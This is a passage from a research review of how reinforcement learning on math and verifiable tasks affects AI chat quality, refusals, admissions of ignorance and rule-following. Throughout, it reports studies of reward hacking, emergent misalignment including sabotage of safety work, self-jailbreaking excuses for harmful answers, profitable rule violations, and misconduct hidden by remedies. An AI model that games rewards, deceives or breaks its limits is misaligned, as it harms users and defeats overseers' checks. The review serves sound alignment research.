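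The conversation and programming scores rose suddenly and together, which also suggests that the model was learning how to present its answers more than it was learning tact. After one pass through the math problems, the MATH-500 score had already risen to 75.6, but the AlpacaEval 2 score was 3.0, and the score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, had fallen from 58.5 to 7.3. By the fifth pass, AlpacaEval 2 had risen to 27.2 and HumanEval to 81.1. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the early variation to how quickly each run learned the format of a response.

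Learning to stop can't explain chat training's advantage over math training, though, because the chat model hit the token limit almost as rarely (1.4%).

Math training did much less for models that could already answer properly. The Llama model in the table gained only 2.5 points from training on math with a verifier. This is weak evidence by itself, because the model's MATH-500 score rose by only 3.2 points, so there was little improvement to transfer.

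Bhaskar and colleagues provide a better case. They used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B to answer requests, then trained it on math alone. Its MATH-500 score rose from 13.0 to 21.5, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended conversation, fell from 26.8 to 25.3. For a version that wrote out its thinking before answering, the math score rose from 18.8 to 24.7 and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.7 to 28.5.

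The sequential runs had similar results. Yin and colleagues trained their finished chat model further on math with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score rose slightly from 79.4 to 80.2. Training the chat model on web questions with a verifier instead left both scores almost unchanged, at 60.4 and 78.7. Training on math first and chat second produced the best MATH-500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs (83.2) and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The math stage therefore looks harmless on Arena-Hard but harmful on AlpacaEval 2, and it is unclear why the two conversation tests disagree.

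At a much larger scale, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores after each stage of training for one of the first widely used reasoning models. A stage of reinforcement learning on math, code and logic raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 59.0 to 74.0. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but its Arena-Hard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. A later stage that added preference rewards raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3.

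Although these experiments used different models, training recipes and judges, rewarding correct answers usually raised or lowered win rates by a few points in models that could already hold a conversation. The gain of more than 25 points seems specific to base models.

Results from published math-trained models are harder to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues report that such models lag in chat, based mainly on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests. A judge scores each response from −100 to 100 using a checklist specific to the request. SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on math with reinforcement learning, scored 4.9, compared with −65.8 for the base model and 22.2 for the vendor's instruction-tuned version. OpenThinker2-7B, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, also trailed the vendor's version on WildBench, scoring 15.8, but beat it on AlpacaEval 2 (47.7 against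 37.1) and in creative writing (68.4 against 49.8). Whether math-trained models lag in chat therefore depends partly on the test.

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the math prompts with chat prompts and scored all responses with the reward model, the MATH-500 score stayed at 78.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 score was 54.0. Using a verifier for the math half raised the MATH-500 score to 81.0 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 46.5. They attribute this to the verifier, but in that run they also divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring the two rewards closer in scale, which may have weakened the signal from the chat half.

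### What a win rate measures

All of these win rates come from judge models, and the size of an effect depends heavily on the judge. When Yin and colleagues rejudged three of their models on AlpacaEval 2 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score of the model trained on math with a verifier fell from 29.9 to 8.9, and that of the model trained on chat with a reward model fell from 61.2 to 21.9. The model trained on web questions with a verifier scored 11.4 under Gemini. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between math and chat shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. Gemini did not judge the untrained model or the one trained on math with a reward model. Its scores therefore support the advantage of chat training, but they don't show whether math training helped at all, or how much of the gap is due to the prompts and how much to the reward.

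A judge and a reward model may also share preferences that people don't. The overlap is unusually direct in *DeepSeek-R1*, which trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that another model made using Arena-Hard's prompt format. Some of the 17-point gain on Arena-Hard in a later training stage may come from learning what that kind of judge favors. *DeepSeek-R1* used preference rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against the reward model risked reward hacking.

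Length is the best-known bias of this kind, and it doesn't explain the main result. The chat-trained Qwen model wrote longer replies on AlpacaEval 2, with a median of 729 tokens compared with about 440 for the models trained with verifiers, but the test corrects for length. A similar correction for length and formatting on Arena-Hard lowered the chat model's score only from 79.4 to 77.0, which left it 14 points ahead of the math model.

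These corrections don't account for other habits. Bhaskar and colleagues counted replies in which the model ended by coaxing the user to continue, or praised its own answer as comprehensive or thorough. After chat training with a reward model, the share of replies that ended with coaxing rose by 18 percentage points in the model that replied directly and by 23 in the one that thought first. Self-praise rose by 11 and 22 points, respectively. Win rates rose throughout, although many users would find these habits irritating and some might call them manipulative.

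Win rates can also rise while a model gets worse at following explicit instructions. In the same experiments, the version of Llama-3.1-8B that replies directly improved from 26.8 to 46.7 on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 50.5 to 36.8 on IFEval, which tests this skill. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reports a lower IFEval score after RLHF, and suggests that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict constraints. For example, a reply that ignores a request to avoid commas may still read better.

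Human judgements are scarce. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked replies to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B to the direct version 62% of the time, and judge models also favoured the thinking version. But they preferred the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the direct version in 60% of comparisons, even though judge models had scored the direct version higher on both AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. If two models were equally good, the standard deviation of a win rate over 50 prompts would be about 7 points, so neither result is conclusive. Still, the second result is a reason not to treat a judge model's score as a human preference.

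Even a perfect measure of preference would leave most of value alignment untested. None of Yin and colleagues' nine tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, admits ignorance or treats people fairly. They caution that reward models and judges can carry social biases, and that training a model to score well with them can amplify those biases. Chat training could in principle raise a model's win rate while making such biases worse.

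### Rewarding thought before a chat reply

Math training often teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, and that habit might help in conversation even if correct answers are the wrong thing to reward there. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this by having models write a plan and then a reply. A reward model scored only the reply. Training reinforced plans that were followed by high-scoring replies, much as math training with a verifier reinforces the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

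Each thinking model had a counterpart trained to reply directly, with the same prompts and reward model. In all six comparisons using GRPO, the thinking model scored 3 to 13 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached 58.7 with thinking and 45.6 without. Some of the advantage existed before reinforcement learning, because SFT had taught the thinking models to plan. For Llama-3.1-8B, the thinking version led by 2.9 points after SFT and by 5.6 after reinforcement learning. The thinking version also did worse in creative writing, scoring 80.9 against 84.2.

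Thinking by itself doesn't improve conversation. When Bhaskar and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before replying, its win rate fell from 42.0% to 21.8%. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.5 after training on math and 52.3 after training on chat with a reward model. Before chat training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to plan by outlining the sections in order. Afterward, it listed the constraints in a request, grouped related ideas and revised earlier parts of the plan.

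The same training can make a model quicker to exploit a flaw in the reward. In a separate experiment, Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's responses and 19% of the direct model's. By step 100, it appeared in about 95% of each model's responses.

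## Does training on math change what a model refuses or admits it does not know?

A high win rate doesn't show whether a model will refuse to help with a crime or admit that it doesn't know an answer. Math training rarely calls for either, because its requests are harmless and its problems nearly always have solutions. So it might leave a model's refusals unchanged, or it might weaken them because nothing in the training rewards keeping them.

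Two studies of how models respond to harmful requests seem to contradict each other. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR on math or code keeps a model's safety behavior intact. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports that models complied with under 5% of harmful requests before training on harmless reasoning data and 60 to 95% afterward.

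### What the two studies found

Cho and colleagues compared six models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT with the models they started from. They gave each model 1,418 prompts from five test sets covering hate speech, physical danger and other kinds of harm, and used a classifier to judge whether each response was harmful. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points and SFT raised it by about 25. The results look different run by run. These are the percentages of harmful responses across all the prompts.

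| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on math | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on math (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
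| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The average fall in the share of harmful responses after RLVR comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had little safety behavior before the training. In the other four runs, the share rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. For the 32-billion-parameter chat model, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest test set, a change nearly four times its standard error. Cho and colleagues tested whether RLVR made models more harmful on average across all the runs, and finding no average increase doesn't show that RLVR left each model unchanged.

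The chat models also learned very little math from RLVR. The smaller one went from 77.2 to 76.2 on MATH-500 and the larger one from 81.6 to 82.2, while the two SFT models reached 93.2 and 91.6. Some of RLVR's advantage may therefore exist because the training had so little effect. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT damages other abilities more than reinforcement learning does, even when both teach the same amount. A gap would therefore probably remain if RLVR taught as much math as SFT, but it might be much smaller than the one in the table.

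Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests. They fixed the length of each model's thinking at 500 tokens and had GPT-5 rate the final answer for harm. When asked directly, the models still classified 95 to 99% of the requests as unsafe. But in 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the model first identified the request as harmful in its thinking and then made an excuse for answering it. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

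To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach stopped one model whenever it wrote a sentence containing an excuse and regenerated the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences weakened an internal signal associated with classifying a request as harmful, while the replacements barely changed it. When Yong and Bach artificially strengthened the signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

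### The argument that a math reward leaves safety alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect RLVR to preserve safety. In their model, a response to a prompt belongs to one of several types, and each type has a fixed chance g of being correct and a fixed chance s of being safe. If training finds the best policy for the RLVR objective, it multiplies the starting probability of each type by

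$$w=\exp(g/\beta)$$

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the weight on the KL penalty. Successful types become more common, and average safety changes only if those types are more or less safe than the others. Cho and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[s]\,\right|\le\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The covariance and the average on the right both describe the starting model. Their proof in fact shows that the two sides are equal.

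Suppose a prompt has two equally likely types of response, one that always succeeds and one that never does, and β is 1. Then w is about 2.718 for the successful type and 1 for the other, with an average of 1.859. Training raises the probability of the successful type from 0.5 to 2.718/3.718, or 0.731. If both types are safe 90% of the time, the covariance is zero and average safety stays at 0.90. If the successful type is safe only 70% of the time, average safety starts at 0.80, the covariance is −0.086, and safety changes by

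$$\frac{-0.086}{1.859}\approx-0.046,$$

which leaves it at about 0.754.

The protection gets weaker as β shrinks, and Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.001 or less in their training. With β that small, the best policy would produce the successful type almost every time, so safety in the example would fall to 0.70. The theorem doesn't cover runs without a KL penalty, such as the one by Huan and colleagues, because w is undefined when β is zero.

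Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit that depends only on how far the policy moves. In the example with a tiny β, this limit is 1, which rules out nothing because s itself lies between 0 and 1.

### Why the bound doesn't cover harmful requests

A more basic problem is that the bound holds for one prompt at a time. On a math problem about a train's speed, practically every response is safe, so the covariance is zero. On a harmful request, every response gets zero math reward, so w is the same for every type and the covariance is also zero. The theory therefore predicts that math training has no effect on refusals.

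Training on math can change how a model responds to other prompts, because the same weights produce all its responses. An update that makes the model more likely to work through a math problem to the end might also make it more likely to work through a request it should refuse. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is averaged over the training prompts, none of which are harmful.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, write down this effect for small updates. If x_j is the log-odds of some behavior on prompt j, an update on a batch of other prompts changes it by approximately

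$$\Delta x_j\approx\eta\sum_i P_i\,\langle\nabla x_i,\nabla x_j\rangle.$$

Here η is the step size and P_i is how strongly the rewards on prompt i push the behavior up or down. The inner product is large when the same change in the weights affects the behavior on both prompts. Cho and colleagues' prediction for harmful requests holds only if these products are zero or at least cancel out.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw the effect when they trained two models to judge whether programs were correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a fixed reward. The verdict "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. No such input exists for a correct program, so the reward always favored the right verdict on correct programs. But when a "buggy" verdict on a faulty program earned three times as much on average as "correct", the trained models called only 45% and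 52% of the correct programs correct. They had learned to answer "buggy" from the faulty programs, and they often gave the same answer on correct programs, where the reward opposed it.

Math training can affect safety in the same way. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when several safety-trained models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, their safety scores fell as their KL divergence from the original safety-trained versions grew, though larger models lost less. KL divergence is only a rough guide to such losses. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between it and the drop in performance on other tasks.

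The small changes in Cho and colleagues' chat models are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain. Further experiments are needed to tell whether the changes would stay small in other models.

### Why the results differ

The two studies have consistent results for SFT. Yong and Bach tested nine models, five of which were trained to reason with SFT alone and a sixth with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues also tested one of the nine, s1.1-32B, and found that it gave harmful responses more than four times as often as its starting model.

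The disagreement is about reinforcement learning, and Yong and Bach's side depends on two models that they list as trained by reinforcement learning alone. One is NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning. Yong and Bach acknowledge in a footnote that NVIDIA started from a DeepSeek model that had already been through SFT on another model's reasoning. The other is a model that Huan and colleagues trained with GRPO from Qwen3-14B-Base. A base model may never have learned to refuse reliably. If the starting figure of under 5% comes from the vendor's chat version, as seems likely, the comparison counts refusals this model never learned as refusals it lost. Neither model is evidence of what reinforcement learning on math does to a chat model whose refusals are intact.

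Differences between the tests would produce different figures even for the same model:

- **Prompts.** StrongREJECT contains only plainly harmful requests. Cho and colleagues' sets also include polarizing topics such as immigration, where a response need not be harmful.
- **Grading.** Yong and Bach count an answer as harmful if it scores above 1 on a five-point scale, and a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scores 2. The classifier that Cho and colleagues used ignores vague or very short answers.
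- **Length.** Yong and Bach gave every model 500 tokens of thinking, which left room for an excuse. Cho and colleagues only added an instruction to think step by step, so their chat models may have reached an answer sooner. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers prevented them from thinking.
- **Formatting.** Yong and Bach used the system prompts that each developer recommends. Cho and colleagues used a bare template, which may be why their chat models gave harmful responses to 10 to 15% of prompts even before training.

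*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that compared reasoning models with chat models on six kinds of conduct, but it doesn't settle the question. Its headline safety figure, a fall from 80% to 20%, comes from models that learned from a stronger model's reasoning, not from models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper also reports that models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave more stereotyped responses to neutral prompts than chat models did (14.4% compared with 4.9%) and produced more toxic text.

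But one of those GRPO models, DeepScaleR, was trained from a DeepSeek model that had already been through SFT, and Kini and colleagues measured its drift from Qwen's chat model instead. On prompts that test for toxic text, the KL divergence from the chat model was 346 for DeepScaleR and 357 for the DeepSeek model. Most of the drift was probably there before the reinforcement learning began.

Together, these results are strong evidence that SFT on long reasoning can badly weaken refusals. The evidence on reinforcement learning suggests a small loss in chat models. *Tulu 3*'s safety average fell by a similar amount, 1.7 points, over its final RLVR stage. None of these studies followed a chat model through a long run of reinforcement learning that greatly improved its math, which is the case developers would most want to know about.

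### Restoring refusals

A small amount of safety data may repair even a large loss of refusals. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to the roughly 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then retrained from the same chat model. Compliance with harmful requests from StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores on math and graduate science didn't suffer. The same method reduced a Llama model's compliance from 81.7% to 8.1%.

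The repair was less complete against prompts designed to get around refusals. On one large collection of these prompts, the repaired s1.1-7B complied 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the thinking, so the extra examples seem to have done more to stop the model from acting on its excuses than from making them.

The timing of safety training may matter. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples into the reasoning data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding safety training to s1.1-7B after its reasoning training, using ordinary SFT, made the model safer but worse at reasoning. Safety training can also make a model's answers safer without making the model better at judging whether a given answer is safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in two reasoning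 models, one of which got worse at judging safety, in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*.

All of the repaired models had learned to reason by imitation. The same repairs might work differently on a model that lost some of its refusals through reinforcement learning.

### Answering questions that have no answer

Math training affects a model's willingness to admit ignorance much more directly. In ordinary RLVR, a guess with a 1% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" gets 0. If s in Cho and colleagues' formula stands for admitting ignorance instead of safety, the covariance is negative on the training problems, so the formula predicts that training will make such admissions rarer.

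Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that training on math made four models less likely to admit they didn't know an answer. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition problems and told it with every problem to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then used three tests to measure how often the models gave that reply to unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% before training to 8% after. Rates also fell on factual questions, such as where all the aliens live, although the training contained only math. After training, no model admitted ignorance on more than 16% of the unanswerable questions in any test.

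Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" as the answer to them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and to 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell moderately, from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of contest problems, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The smallest model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

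It is hard to tell from these tests whether the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, as Shi and colleagues infer from the factual result. All of the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all on math. In a check of the method for writing unanswerable problems, about 13% of its output didn't meet the standard, so the training may have rewarded the model for giving up on some problems it could have solved.

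A model can become more willing to decline one kind of question and less willing to decline another. The GRPO models that Kini and colleagues tested declined 16.7% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 24.5% for the chat models. But they declined 15.8% of simple questions about whether an action was wrong, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. Some of this difference may come from earlier SFT, but no single refusal rate can describe how cautious a model is.

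### Paying for "I don't know"

Several studies from 2026 change the reward itself. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) pays 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an adjustable amount a for "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Admitting ignorance therefore pays better when

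$$p<\frac{1+a}{2}.$$

When a is 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, and when a is 0.4, that threshold rises to 70%. The developer has to choose a, and the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which can't be determined from an answer key.

Training may not apply such a threshold question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model on grade-school problems and gave it a fixed reward for saying "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Their rule of thumb is that a model keeps answering as long as its average attempt earns more than "I don't know" does, so if a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" must earn less than about 0.70. No run below that limit collapsed into mostly saying "I don't know". When the reward was too high, the trained model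 answered at most a fifth of the problems and declined many that it could have solved.

One way to discourage blanket refusals is to reward a model for identifying what is missing from an unanswerable question as well as for declining to answer it, as Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) do in *Abstain-R1*. Their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable ones.

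*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with chat versions of the same models. The chat models were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The reasoning models were worse at declining, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They also declined less reliably than the 83 people in a parallel experiment. Because the reasoning models had been through many kinds of training, these results can't be attributed to math training alone.

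The reasoning models usually identified the missing information early, using at most about a quarter of their thinking, and much of the rest may have been wasted. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that penalizes further thinking once a model has determined whether anything is missing. It improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the thinking by 44%. Some of their test questions had subjective answers, which makes them the closest of all these to questions of value. But the average covers every kind of unanswerable question, so it can't show whether the reward helped with the subjective ones.

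## Does conduct rewarded in one domain spread to others?

When Shi and colleagues rewarded models for answering "I don't know" to unanswerable math problems, the models also began to give that answer to unanswerable factual questions. If good conduct spreads that easily, a developer could teach it on tasks with checkable answers and expect it to carry over to other tasks. Bad conduct could spread the same way, so a model that learned to cheat on checkable tasks might also become dishonest in conversation. Researchers documented this harmful spread before they documented the beneficial kind.

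### How narrow training produced broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with replies containing unrequested security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from the original study. Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment on the same questions. The flawed code led to broad misalignment only when the model supplied it unasked, which suggests that the model learned something from the apparent motive.

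Training on wrong answers in other subjects has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in math and seven other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme as ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause this misalignment.

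So training on math can change a model's conduct elsewhere, at least for the worse. But a working verifier rewards correct answers, and these results give little reason to think that training on correct answers does harm. The results also can't show whether it helps, because the test counts malicious or unethical replies, which GPT-4o rarely gives even without this training, so there was almost no room for improvement.

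Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or cars. The model became misaligned, although the grader provided only scores, not examples of malicious replies. They infer that the model could already represent misaligned conduct and that training only had to reinforce it.

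### Cheating learned in coding environments

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe that study's design and repeat it on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

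MacDiarmid and colleagues first made sure that their models knew some ways to cheat. They either described the cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them, or trained the model on synthetic documents that mention them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks whose automatic tests the cheats can fool, and tested them in unrelated situations. They found that the models began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work, at about the same point in training when they learned to cheat.

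Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with mixed results. When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When only the documents described them, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. Broader misalignment followed cheating in only some runs.

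Their overall misalignment rate is an average of six tests, and it also depends heavily on one of them, Frame Colleague. In one of the worst runs, on the smaller Olmo model, the overall rate was 12.8%. The model misbehaved in 65% of cases on Frame Colleague and in at most 5.5% on any other test. Without Frame Colleague, the average would be 2.4%. In a second run, the same model misbehaved in 39% of cases on that test, so chance also plays a large part.

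Some of the harm may come from reading about cheating rather than being rewarded for it. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment rate before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise in theirs. Wang and colleagues report that reward hacking on real coding tasks made the model more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The studies suggest that learning to cheat leads more readily to related kinds of dishonesty than to general malice toward people.

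### Remedies that hide the problem

MacDiarmid and colleagues added ordinary safety training with RLHF afterward. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original effect remained in agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by itself with tools.

A second remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better, reducing emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable, so that cheating no longer implies bad intent. They remove that prompt before using the model. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train its Claude models.

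Dubiński and colleagues show that such remedies can leave the misconduct in place but make it harder to find. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of flawed code and good conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when they used a system prompt to instruct the model to format its answers as Python strings, as in the coding examples, 25% were misaligned. The rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were flawed code. In another experiment, they mixed ordinary recipes with poisonous recipes for fish. The trained model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

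Inoculation can have a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When they later used that prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if a different model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In tests on a second model, including written-out reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate. Reinforcement learning normally trains a model on its own answers and written-out reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked well for Anthropic, but Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning.

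The size of the remaining problem varies widely. When Dubiński and colleagues trained on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. Still, researchers checking whether something went wrong in math training should ask some of the test questions in the format of a math problem, as well as in ordinary conversation.

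### When an accurate reward teaches rule-breaking

In reward hacking, the score is wrong, as when a program passes its tests but doesn't work. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows that a reward can also train a model to break rules when it measures useful work correctly, so a verifier with a good answer key doesn't necessarily prevent bad conduct.

Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on simulated office work. In one task, the model completes computing jobs on its own machine or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send, but requests over the limit still produce real output, which counts toward the reward. Shen designed the tasks so that the model could always reach the goal within the rules, but some violations would earn more reward than any permitted course of action. He calls these violations profitable.

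The table compares the untrained model with two trained versions on this task. One learned from the task reward alone, and the other also lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it broke a rule.

| Result | Untrained | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Task completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Real work under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
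| Real work under a looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the model better at its job. It did more work even under the looser limit, which allowed the extra requests, so a developer who measured only output would have seen steady progress. Adding the penalty reduced output only slightly under the looser limit, where the model still used the extra requests. It had apparently learned to follow the limit it was given rather than just to send fewer requests.

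Including such a conflict in only some of the training tasks delayed the rule-breaking but didn't prevent it. Shen compared a model that met conflicts in all of its training tasks with one that met them in 25%. After the same amount of training, the first committed profitable violations in 81.3% of attempts and the second in 18.8%. With continued training on the 25% mixture, the rate reached 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts, after 128 updates.

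Most math problems used for RLVR contain no conflict of this kind, because their only instruction is to find the answer. A conflict appears when the instructions forbid something that would help, such as looking up a solution or running code, but the verifier checks only the final number. This is more likely when developers train models to use tools. Shen's results suggest that a developer should look for such conflicts even if they appear in only a minority of the training data.

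### How large a penalty has to be

Write V_c for the reward of the best permitted course of action and V_s for the reward of the best violation, before any penalty. If every violation costs λ, the best permitted course is the better choice exactly when

$$\lambda>V_s-V_c.$$

The penalty has to exceed the advantage of breaking the rules, regardless of how serious the violation is. In one of Shen's tasks, preparing a release of billing software, the best permitted course earns 0.87 and a known violation earns 0.91. A penalty of 0.03 would leave the violation ahead, at 0.88. A penalty of 0.05 would lower it to 0.86, which is enough if no other violation earns more than 0.91. Shen used a penalty of 1.

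The condition assumes that the checker catches every violation. Shen's does, because it reads the full record of what the model did. If a checker caught only a fraction q of violations, the average penalty would be qλ, and λ would have to exceed (V_s − V_c)/q. With an advantage of 0.04 and a checker that catches one violation in ten, the penalty would have to be above 0.4. For conduct such as subtly misleading a user, q may be small and hard to estimate.

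Even a large enough penalty may not stop a model from breaking rules once it has learned to. When Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, it still did so in 34 of 48 attempts on the computing task, compared with 44 when training continued without the penalty. One likely reason is that GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group's average. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, they all lose the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the penalty, and the update favors whichever violation earned the most. Applying the penalty from the start, while the model still often follows the rules, avoids this problem.

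### Rule-following on unfamiliar tasks

Shen next tested whether learning to follow one kind of rule carries over to another. The models had trained on tasks with limits on resources. On 32 new tasks, they had to prepare a product for release, and partway through, the owner changed the required evidence and approval. The model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. Both models did all of the required work.

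The untrained model had a rate of 67.2%. Training on the task reward alone lowered it by about 14 points, and training with the penalty raised it by about 22, which together account for the 36-point gap. Both the bad conduct and the good had spread to a type of task that neither model had trained on.

The difference was much smaller on a harder set of 32 tasks, which combined changing evidence with permissions that the owner revoked and later restored. The penalized model succeeded in 36 of 64 attempts, the other trained model in 29, and the untrained model in 27. In another experiment, Shen trained models only on software repair and tested them on allocating a budget. The rate of profitable violations was 45.2% without the penalty, 27.4% with it, and 32.3% for the untrained model.

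This is good evidence that rule-following can transfer between tasks, though it comes from a single small model. The new rules are also much like the old ones, since the instructions state both and a program can check whether the model followed them. Transfer between such verifiable kinds of conduct doesn't show that a model that respects a limit on requests would also be fair to two people in a dispute.

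### Rewarding good conduct directly

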